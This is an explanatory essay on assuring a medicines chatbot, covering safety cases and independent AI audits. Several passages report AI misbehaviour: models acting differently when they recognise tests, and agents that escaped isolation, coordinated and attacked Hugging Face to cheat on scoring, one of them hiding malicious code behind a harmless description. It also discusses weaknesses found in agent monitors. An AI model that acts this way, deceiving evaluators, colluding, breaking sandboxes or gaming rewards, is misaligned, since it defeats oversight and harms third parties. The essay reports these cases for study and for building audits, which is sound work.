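### Errors too rare to notice

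Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Checking a draft is also a search for something that is usually absent, though it differs from searching a picture.

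Having pharmacists read every draft that passes the dose check would create these conditions. They would read 9,330 drafts a day to find 20 errors, or about one in 467. At three minutes per draft, this would take 466 hours a day. More than a quarter of the 670 drafts that the dose check flags are wrong, so a pharmacist reading those finds a real error every few minutes. Automatic checks therefore help by concentrating errors in the drafts that people review, as well as by catching errors.

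### Blame without control

Kroll and colleagues observed that blame for a missed error tends to move down to the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over.

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge the company. Federal investigators also criticised Uber, which had no adequate measures against inattention and had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The driver could have watched the road, but inattention was a predictable result of the job Uber had designed, in which a person sat for hours in a car that rarely needed help.

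A pharmacist in the medicines service can be responsible for a condition missing from a draft if she had the entry in front of her and time to read it. She can't be responsible for the strength of a syrup that nobody mentioned, or for a draft that reached her after four hours in the queue. The log has to record what she could see, how long she had and how many drafts were waiting, so that people can tell these cases apart afterwards.

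### Designing the review

**Seeded errors.** Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards whether she spotted them. The health service could likewise put drafts with known errors into the pharmacists' queue and block them from reaching users. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) found that short sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. The sessions mainly made people more willing to report a target, so false alarms are likely to rise too.

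Seeding drafts with known errors also measures how often reviewers miss errors, which nothing else in the system does. If pharmacists miss 6 of 50 seeded errors in a month, their miss rate is about 12%, though with so few drafts the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 24%. The seeded errors have to resemble real ones, including missing conditions and wrong products. If they are all absurd doses, the pharmacists will score well, but their scores will be a poor measure of how well they catch real errors.

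**An independent first judgement.** The reviewer can record her own answer before she sees the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think first in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people who took AI advice about nutrition. Taken together, the three methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants disliked the methods that worked best.

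In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested this method with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded an opinion before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The method therefore suits questions on which the reviewer is at least as good as the model. In the medicines service, the pharmacist could enter a child's dose before the screen shows the draft. This would take a few seconds because she has the list open, but doing it for every reply would use time that she needs for suspected overdoses.

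Three clinicians who reviewed 50 diagnoses with the guideline-based scores of Zhang and colleagues rated the tool 4.67 out of 5 for usefulness and said the scores helped them see where to look. The study did not measure whether they found more errors. A high score could also draw attention away from a confidently stated mistake, so the screen should point to the sentence in doubt and the matching line of the entry. It should not put a label such as "approved" on everything else, because in Vaid's experiments that label alone made agents far more willing to copy a cheat.

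**Limits on workload.** In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a computer reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. The study was observational, so more complicated visits may explain part of the fall. US federal rules limit the workload in another repetitive task, allowing one person to examine no more than 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours.

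If the health service applied the same number to flags, 670 a day would need seven pharmacists, each reviewing for about five hours. It could also reduce the flags by fixing the dose check's false alarms. It should not keep the same number of pharmacists and let the time per draft shrink. When the queue reaches its limit, the assistant should stop answering the questions that create most of the flags and send users to a pharmacy or a telephone line instead. The pharmacist on duty should have the authority to make that switch herself.

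## Showing that the system is safe enough

The health service can now measure how many errors its checks catch, but it has not said how many serious errors it would accept. Suppose it sets a target of at most one seriously harmful answer in 100,000, meaning one that could put someone in hospital if followed. The dose check lets through 20 wrong answers a day, most of which would hurt nobody. If 1 in 200 of them is seriously harmful, the assistant gives one such answer every ten days (20 ÷ 200 = 0.1 a day). It gives 100,000 answers in that time, so it just meets the target.

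The target still allows about 36 seriously harmful answers a year. Somebody accountable to the public has to decide whether that is tolerable, given what people would do without the assistant. The figure of 1 in 200 is also a guess. If the true share is 1 in 50, the assistant gives four times as many seriously harmful answers as the target allows, even though its accuracy is the same.

### What a clean run of tests can show

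The most direct evidence would be a long run of realistic tests without a single seriously harmful answer. If the true rate of such answers is *p*, each test has a 1 − *p* chance of not producing one, and *n* independent tests have a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of producing none.

A clean run could be luck, so the service needs to know how high *p* could be before that much luck becomes implausible. By convention, the limit is 5%:

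(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system passes *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 tests without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. A bound of 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 such tests.

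The assistant gets that many questions in 30 days, and a computer could run them much faster. Most of the cost would be paying pharmacists to judge the answers. At three minutes each, that would take 15,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for nine pharmacists.

An assistant that only just meets the target would almost certainly fail this test. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, it would give three seriously harmful answers in 300,000 on average, and the chance of finding none is only 5%. To have a three-in-four chance of passing, it would have to give seriously harmful answers at a tenth of the target rate.

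Testing only the guess of 1 in 200 would not save any work. By the same rule, the service would need 600 wrong answers, none of them seriously harmful. At 20 a day, they would take 30 days to collect, and reviewers would have to find them among 300,000 answers. Inventing wrong answers would be quicker, but they might not resemble the model's real mistakes.

### Failure rates beyond the reach of testing

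Some systems have much stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an aircraft system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

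Finding and fixing faults does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli studied a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing and repair improve a program more slowly over time. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing each one improves the program less. When testers ran one command-and-control system for nearly 12 times as long, the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

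They also calculated that, if all we know about a program is that it has run for some time without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail before it has run for that long again. By this calculation, if the medicines assistant has gone a month without giving a seriously harmful answer, it has only about an 8% chance of getting through the following year without giving one.

These results do not set one limit for all software, because what testing can show depends on the system and the budget. Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they ever proposed a fixed numerical limit. They add that cheap computing has made very long test runs feasible, which shifts the doubt to the test equipment and the means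 of deciding which answers are right.

The medicines assistant is in this position. Its target is far looser than an aircraft's, and the service could have a second language model mark 300,000 answers over a weekend. But if the second model overlooks half of the seriously harmful answers, a run that finds none supports an upper bound of only 2 in 100,000 on the rate of such answers. To calculate that bound, the service must know what share the second model overlooks, which it can find out only by testing that model on answers that pharmacists have judged.

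### When a clean run stops counting

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the system doesn't change. The first assumption fails if the service makes its 300,000 questions by rewording 3,000 originals 100 times each. If all the versions of a question tend to succeed or fail together, the service has the equivalent of only 3,000 tests, and the bound is 1 in 1,000.

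The assistant can stop meeting the target when its users change, even if the software stays the same. Suppose the rate of seriously harmful answers is 1 in 1,000,000 for questions about adults and 1 in 20,000 for questions about children.

| Share of questions about children | Seriously harmful answers per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 10%, as in the tests | 0.59 |
| 30%, during a winter flu outbreak | 1.57 |

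Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody could use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another. The service can partly avoid this problem by setting targets and testing separately for adults and children.

Model updates cause a different problem, because the tests were done on the old version. If the supplier changes the model every three weeks, a service that needs 30 days of real questions as evidence will never finish collecting it for any one version. Even a repair can make things worse. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the damage a bad fix might do, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be another long run without failures.

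A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as some Claude models have done. More tests of the same kind will not reveal this, since they all measure how the model behaves when tested. The service can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real users' messages, with names removed and spelling mistakes left in.

### Building a safety case

The service has evidence besides tests, such as a hazard analysis, a proof about the dose check and the pharmacists' results on seeded errors. A safety case organises this evidence into an argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

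Evidence about how a system works can make test results count for more. Suppose engineers have examined a system's design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults. By Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, if the system runs for *n* hours of testing without failure, they can expect about another 10*n* hours without one. But this confidence has to come from understanding the design, so the service's engineers can claim it for the dose check but not for the language model.

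A supplier's good record adds only limited confidence in its next system. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula by which someone who knows only that a development method succeeded on all eight past projects should put its chance of success on the ninth at 90%. They conclude that combining different kinds of evidence raises confidence, though not dramatically.

The basic elements of a safety case are claims, evidence, arguments and defeaters. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false. Evidence consists of test results, measurements, proofs and records, and the argument explains why that evidence supports the claim. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. Hawkins distinguishes defeaters that rebut a claim, by giving evidence that it is false, from those that undercut it, by showing that the evidence does not support it. A log entry showing that a child received a double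 dose would rebut the claim that this never happens. Learning that pharmacists had written all the service's test questions would undercut the claim without showing that any answer was wrong.

Hawkins's example is an insulin pump, with the main claim that it is "adequately safe for routine use". The argument first defines the pump, routine use and adequate safety, then makes a separate claim about each hazard: blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. The main claim for the medicines assistant could be that, with a named version of the model and for the first six months, at most one answer in 100,000 to questions on the public website is seriously harmful. Three of the claims that support it might look like this:

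| Claim | Argument and evidence | Defeater | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant almost never gives a dose above the limit for the person who will take it | Every dose comes from the approved list, and a proof shows that the dose check enforces the limits for the recorded age and strength | Parents read the wrong strength from the label | Watch 50 parents use the assistant with real bottles, and add pictures of the labels |
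| Few replies leave out a condition that matters | A second checker compares each reply with the entry, and the service has measured its misses on drafts that passed the dose check | The measurements used invented errors that were easier to spot than real ones | Repeat them with errors from the log |
| A pharmacist takes over every suspected overdose within five minutes | Queue times from a trial, and the staff rota | The trial took place in summer | Simulate the busiest winter weekend, and limit routine questions when the queue is full |

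Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) note in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* that a single factor can undermine several branches of a tree diagram at once without the diagram showing it. The same can happen in a table like this one, where the first two rows both depend on the approved list. An error in the list could lead to a wrong dose that passes the dose check, and also to a missing warning that the second checker cannot notice. The list therefore needs its own claim, with evidence that pharmacists have checked each entry against the manufacturer's leaflet.

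Doubt about whether the argument is sound can affect the overall risk more than the failure rate it claims. Strigini (2025) gives an aviation example in which 90% of newly certified aircraft models have an accident rate of at most 1 in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have a rate of 1 in 100. A passenger on a new model who cannot tell which group it belongs to faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the bad 10%. Similarly, suppose the health service is 90% sure that its assistant meets the target, but allows a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the true rate is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 11 in 100,000 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9). Halving the doubt would nearly halve this figure, whereas a similar cut to the rate in the good scenario would barely change it. Looking for defeaters is therefore often a better use of time than running more tests of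 the same kind.

### Safety cases for advanced AI

In 2024, researchers began to propose safety cases for the most capable AI models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024), an early paper, sorted the possible arguments into four groups. A developer can argue that its AI cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the AI would not cause one even if it could, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

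*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposed that developers of high-risk AI should have to show regulators that its risks are below set limits. As an illustration, it suggested a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the risk that AI-enabled biological weapons would become a major threat to global security. The medicines assistant has the same target, but this risk can't be measured by running 300,000 trials. The paper therefore relies on evidence about a model's outputs, internal workings and training, and about the company's security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies. Turning such evidence into a probability this small would take a great deal of judgement.

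Later, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli and colleagues, 2025) moved closer to older engineering practice by applying the method to whole systems in their settings, whether the AI inside is narrow or general-purpose. Companies have mostly published safety cases about models rather than whole systems. Google DeepMind's 2025 case that its AI could not scheme relied on tests of two abilities that scheming would require: getting around oversight and reasoning about its own situation. This kind of argument no longer holds once a new model passes the tests. Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 reports on the risk of sabotage by its models rely less on what the models cannot do and more on evidence about their behaviour and the company's monitoring. Anthropic describes the risk as very low but not zero.

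The health service can use a developer's case only as evidence about one component, and only if the service runs the same version and the developer's assumptions hold in the service's own system.

### Leveson's objection and the Nimrod

Leveson, whose theory of accidents underlies STPA, opposes the use of safety cases to certify systems. She argues in her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that people can always find an argument that something is safe, whether it is or not. An engineer whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour. In a 2014 mailing-list post, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she argues that reviewers suffer from this confirmation bias too.

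She also doubts that regulators have enough experts to judge every argument a company might make. Norway had about 100 specialists regulating 105 offshore oil and gas installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She says some American companies wanted safety cases to escape strict procedures. She adds that civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records, relies on prescriptive rules instead.

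Her main example is the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost over £400,000, according to the inquiry's report, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

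In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) describes his inquiry's finding that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the Nimrod's safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers, with no involvement from the engineers and crews at its base. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session with 40% of the risks still open or not properly dealt with, including the one that later destroyed the aircraft. Over 30 years the Nimrod had aged, flown more demanding missions and had a history of fuel leaks that caused no alarm, so its record was much weaker evidence of safety than people assumed.

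Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. His inquiry recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", because their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. It also recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write them in-house, keep them short and up to date, and give front-line operators and maintenance staff a major role.

Hawkins's remedy is for engineers to look for defeaters after adding each level of the argument and before adding the next, while they can still change the design. For the medicines assistant, the service could also ask a pharmacist who had no part in building it to write the opposite case, that the assistant will seriously injure someone in its first month. The developers would then have to answer each point with evidence or a change to the system, and an independent review should follow.

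Wilkinson replies in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that Leveson relies too heavily on the Nimrod, and that Britain and Australia counter confirmation bias by having a regulator rigorously challenge each offshore safety case. Wilkinson helped to set up both countries' offshore systems, so he is partly defending his own work. But he makes a good point that rules also rest on a safety argument, namely that anyone who follows them will be safe. Rules also suit a uniform fleet of submarines better than a varied collection of oil platforms, and in practice Britain and Australia combine rules and safety cases.

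Neither side has strong evidence. Wilkinson accepts that few rigorous studies have tested whether safety cases work, and major accidents are so rare that it is hard to isolate the effect of one kind of regulation. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, researchers in the field, call confirmation bias a credible criticism. Leveson's preference for rules based on historical precedent makes sense where there is a long record of accidents, so the health service can follow fixed rules for maximum doses and drug names. There is much less precedent for how parents will misunderstand a language model, so the service needs to state its reasoning there and let others challenge it.

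### Evidence after release

The service can gather much of its evidence after launch if it limits the number of people at risk in the meantime. Suppose it can afford to review 30,000 test answers beforehand, which takes 1,500 hours. If none is seriously harmful, the upper bound is 1 in 10,000. At the full 10,000 answers a day, this would allow one seriously harmful answer every day. At 1,000 a day, it would allow one every ten days, the number the service has already accepted. The service could therefore launch in one region and expand as the evidence grows:

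| Clean answers reviewed so far | Upper bound on the rate | Answers a day that keep the bound at one serious case in ten days |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 3,300 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |

The total amount of review stays the same, but it is spread over months and covers questions from real users. The first users might face ten times the target risk per answer, so in the first stage a pharmacist should read every reply before it goes out, and the queue should include deliberately planted errors.

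Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar approach for aircraft, in which each period of safe operation supports a longer one with more aircraft in service. They accept this approach only when engineers already have good reason to believe the design is sound. For the medicines assistant, that reason has to come from the checks around the model.

**Sampling the log.** After the full launch, a pharmacist could read 100 randomly chosen answers a day in about five hours. If seriously harmful answers occur at the target rate, the pharmacist would find one about every 1,000 days. Random sampling is much better at detecting a change in the rate of ordinary errors. If 20 in 10,000 answers are wrong, the pharmacist should find about six in 30 days. If the service sets an alarm at 12, it will get a false alarm in about 2% of 30-day periods. If the error rate triples, the alarm will go off within 30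 days about 95% of the time.

To find serious cases, the service has to look where it expects them. If half of the serious cases came from 200 questions a day about liquid medicines for children, reading all 200 would take ten hours a day and reveal about one serious case every 20 days. The service could also message parents the next day to ask what they gave and how the child is. The answers would supply some of the feedback missing from its control structure, and might reveal a double dose after a conversation that looked correct in the log.

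**Withdrawing the claim.** The service should decide before launch which events would make it withdraw a claim, because after launch everyone involved will have reasons to explain them away. It does not always have to shut down the whole assistant:

| Event | Claim withdrawn | Immediate action |
|---|---|---|
| 12 wrong answers in the random sample within 30 days | The overall rate is within the target | Return to the previous stage of the launch |
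| A child receives a double dose although the assistant asked for the strength | The assistant almost never gives too high a dose | Stop giving doses in millilitres and send these questions to a pharmacist |
| A suspected overdose waits more than five minutes | A pharmacist takes over in time | Stop answering routine questions until the queue clears |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Every claim that depends on tests of the old version | Go back to the old version, or close the assistant if that is impossible |

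Aviation has a strict version of this practice. Airlines and manufacturers report incidents, investigators look for causes, and the US regulator can order repairs or ground a fleet, as it did with the 737 MAX. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults this way makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. The health service may also have a legal duty to report serious cases.

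**Retesting after a model change.** Before switching to a new model, the service can run the old and new versions side by side for 30 days, sending users only the old version's answers. A program compares the two answers to each question, and pharmacists review the pairs that differ in medicine, dose, conditions or advice. If 3% differ, they read 9,000 pairs instead of 300,000 answers. At three minutes each, this takes 450 hours instead of 15,000.

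The evidence about the old model applies to the new one only where their drafts mean the same thing, so pharmacists also need to check a random sample of the pairs that the program judged equivalent. Comparing single drafts will not show whether the new model's follow-up questions are worse or whether it changes how parents describe a problem. After the switch, the service should therefore go back to 1,000 answers a day on the new version and keep everyone else on the old one until the results come in.

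## Having outsiders assess the system

The health service has now set its own target, written its own tests and judged the results itself. Even if it did so honestly, it may have missed something, because the people who built the medicines assistant share assumptions about how parents will use it. Parents and ministers also can't tell a sound safety case from one that merely suits the health service. An independent assessor can help with both problems by looking at the system afresh, reading records that the public can't see and publishing a conclusion.

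*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators of the leading AI companies had the same access as ordinary users. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and they examined a system once, while the company kept changing it afterwards. Brundage and colleagues want something closer to a financial audit, in which experts with access to confidential information check a company's safety claims and compare its practices with a standard.

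### Terms to settle before the work starts

The health service first has to decide whether the assessor will examine the model, the deployed assistant or the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues prefer to assess the whole organisation, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. For example, an assessor might test the public website thoroughly while a hospital ward uses an older version without the dose check.

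In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. According to *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, the law seems to cover too little to have changed employers' behaviour much. The group adds that badly designed assessments can overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. If the health service commissioned an audit that covered only questions about doses, it could truthfully announce a clean result while patients still got bad advice about combining medicines.

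The assessor also needs a standard for what counts as "seriously harmful". If the service supplies that definition, the assessor can check the service's count but not whether it counted the right things. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let assessors choose their own measures.

Access should include the log, past versions of the approved list, the rota and interviews with pharmacists. The assessor should also be able to switch off the dose check in a test copy to find out how much the system depends on it. The service should not see the test questions beforehand, since its engineers could tune the assistant to them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the assessor, like a financial auditor, draw an unfavourable conclusion if the service refuses access without a good reason.

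Payment is harder to get right. An assessor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee does not depend on the result. In other professions, people typically start to doubt an auditor's independence when one client provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues think auditors of leading AI companies may need a higher threshold because there are so few of these companies. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the company under audit. For the medicines assistant, the health ministry could choose and pay the assessor.

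The contract should let the service correct factual errors and remove patients' details from the report, but not change its conclusions. It should also state when a conclusion expires. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each conclusion name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and lapse when any of them changes materially. The service already has a list of events that would make it withdraw a safety claim, and it could call the assessor back when one of them occurs.

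### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an assessor's conclusion deserves. A high level does not mean that the company's safeguards are good, since an assessor could establish with high assurance that they are terrible.

| Level | Time and access | What the assessor can detect | What the assessor can miss | Rough cost |
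|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; questions to several versions of the model, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; safety cases, samples of training and test logs, staff interviews, and models without their safeguards | Carelessness; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
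| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model and the right to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; records that reveal tampering, and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

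At AAL-1, the assessor relies mostly on the company's own account of what it does. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of questions produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the assessor could say that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. An assessment at either level is unlikely to expose fraud.

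The paper recommends AAL-1 for all of the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it described the two higher levels as not yet feasible. AAL-4 uses ideas from arms control and might one day let the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety.

The levels draw on other industries' experience, because hardly anyone has carried out such audits of AI companies. The cost figures are loose estimates, and several authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would get more work if governments adopted the scheme. Still, the scheme is useful to buyers. If a supplier says that outsiders have assessed its model, the health service can ask what those assessors would have missed.

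### Confirming claims and looking for trouble

An assessor can check whether a claim is true or look for problems nobody has listed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, does both.

METR checked Anthropic's claims when it reviewed the company's report on the risks of using AI to speed up AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the confidential version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public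 claim may well have been true, but only someone who had read both versions could see how much doubt it left out.

Looking for problems a company hasn't listed takes different work from confirming its written claims. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which METR reported in October, also found new weaknesses. Confirming the two companies' written claims would probably not have revealed these weaknesses, because the companies couldn't have listed weaknesses they didn't know about.

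The health service needs both kinds of assessment. To confirm its claim about overdoses, an assessor could send staged messages at busy times and measure how long a pharmacist takes to reply. The assessor could also rerun the service's test with parents and real bottles, and watch for problems the service had not expected. Confirming the claim has a clear end, but the search for problems stops only when the money runs out, and finding nothing may only mean that the assessor was unlucky or unskilled. The contract should therefore reserve time for open-ended searching, or confirming known claims will use up the whole budget.

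### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks, some of which the designers had accidentally made impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, another AI company, apparently to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could cheat.

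OpenAI agreed on 29 July to an outside inquiry. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. On 26 August OpenAI published 37 pages of findings, and METR and Redwood published 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covered seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal what they did. OpenAI added the question of whether the test itself had contributed. The parties agreed to exclude how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone, and whether the company's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate. The inquiry could therefore establish what the agents had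 done, but not whether OpenAI had been careless.

METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it free credits for OpenAI's models, and METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. The investigators needed the credits because they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to use AI agents to do most of the reading.

Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the agent reading the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign of deliberate lying but doubts that it would have detected any. The problem of shared errors thus also arises in an assessor's own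 tools. Using another company's model might have reduced it, but OpenAI would probably have had to let a competitor's model read its confidential transcripts.

The findings also depended on what OpenAI chose to provide. For the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by a much simpler rule. They then revised their report substantially. To test whether anything important was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

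An assessor could test the medicines assistant's log in much the same way, by having 100 people each ask one question on the public website and then checking whether all 100 exchanges are in the log. If they are, then by the 3/*n* rule, no more than about 3% of exchanges are missing from the log.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. For example, it limited quotations from the agents' written reasoning to 30, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from the cases it notes. METR also changed the emphasis and tone of some passages after OpenAI's comments. It admits in a footnote that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

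On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that nobody should call the report independent "in any sense", because OpenAI controlled the text and future access. That goes too far, since METR published its terms, described its weaknesses in detail and reported facts that embarrassed OpenAI. But the commenter is right about future access, and METR's footnote shows that the concern influenced what it wrote.

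### Evaluators with a desk at the company

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company for an extended period, while it trains and uses its models. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give evaluators this kind of access in September 2026. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators.

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reports.

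The power to redact can matter a lot even without a veto. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning and have to trust METR.

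OpenAI named its four embedded assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
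| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed during its largest round of training by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within that round |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A six-week pilot and a public report |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, gives unusually full terms for an outside assessment. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff who take part. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it can ask for more during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant these requests, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only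 internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised, and that Goodfire's role resembles contract work.

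Other researchers made similar criticisms in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. When an employee approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation unless OpenAI has approved that employee in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

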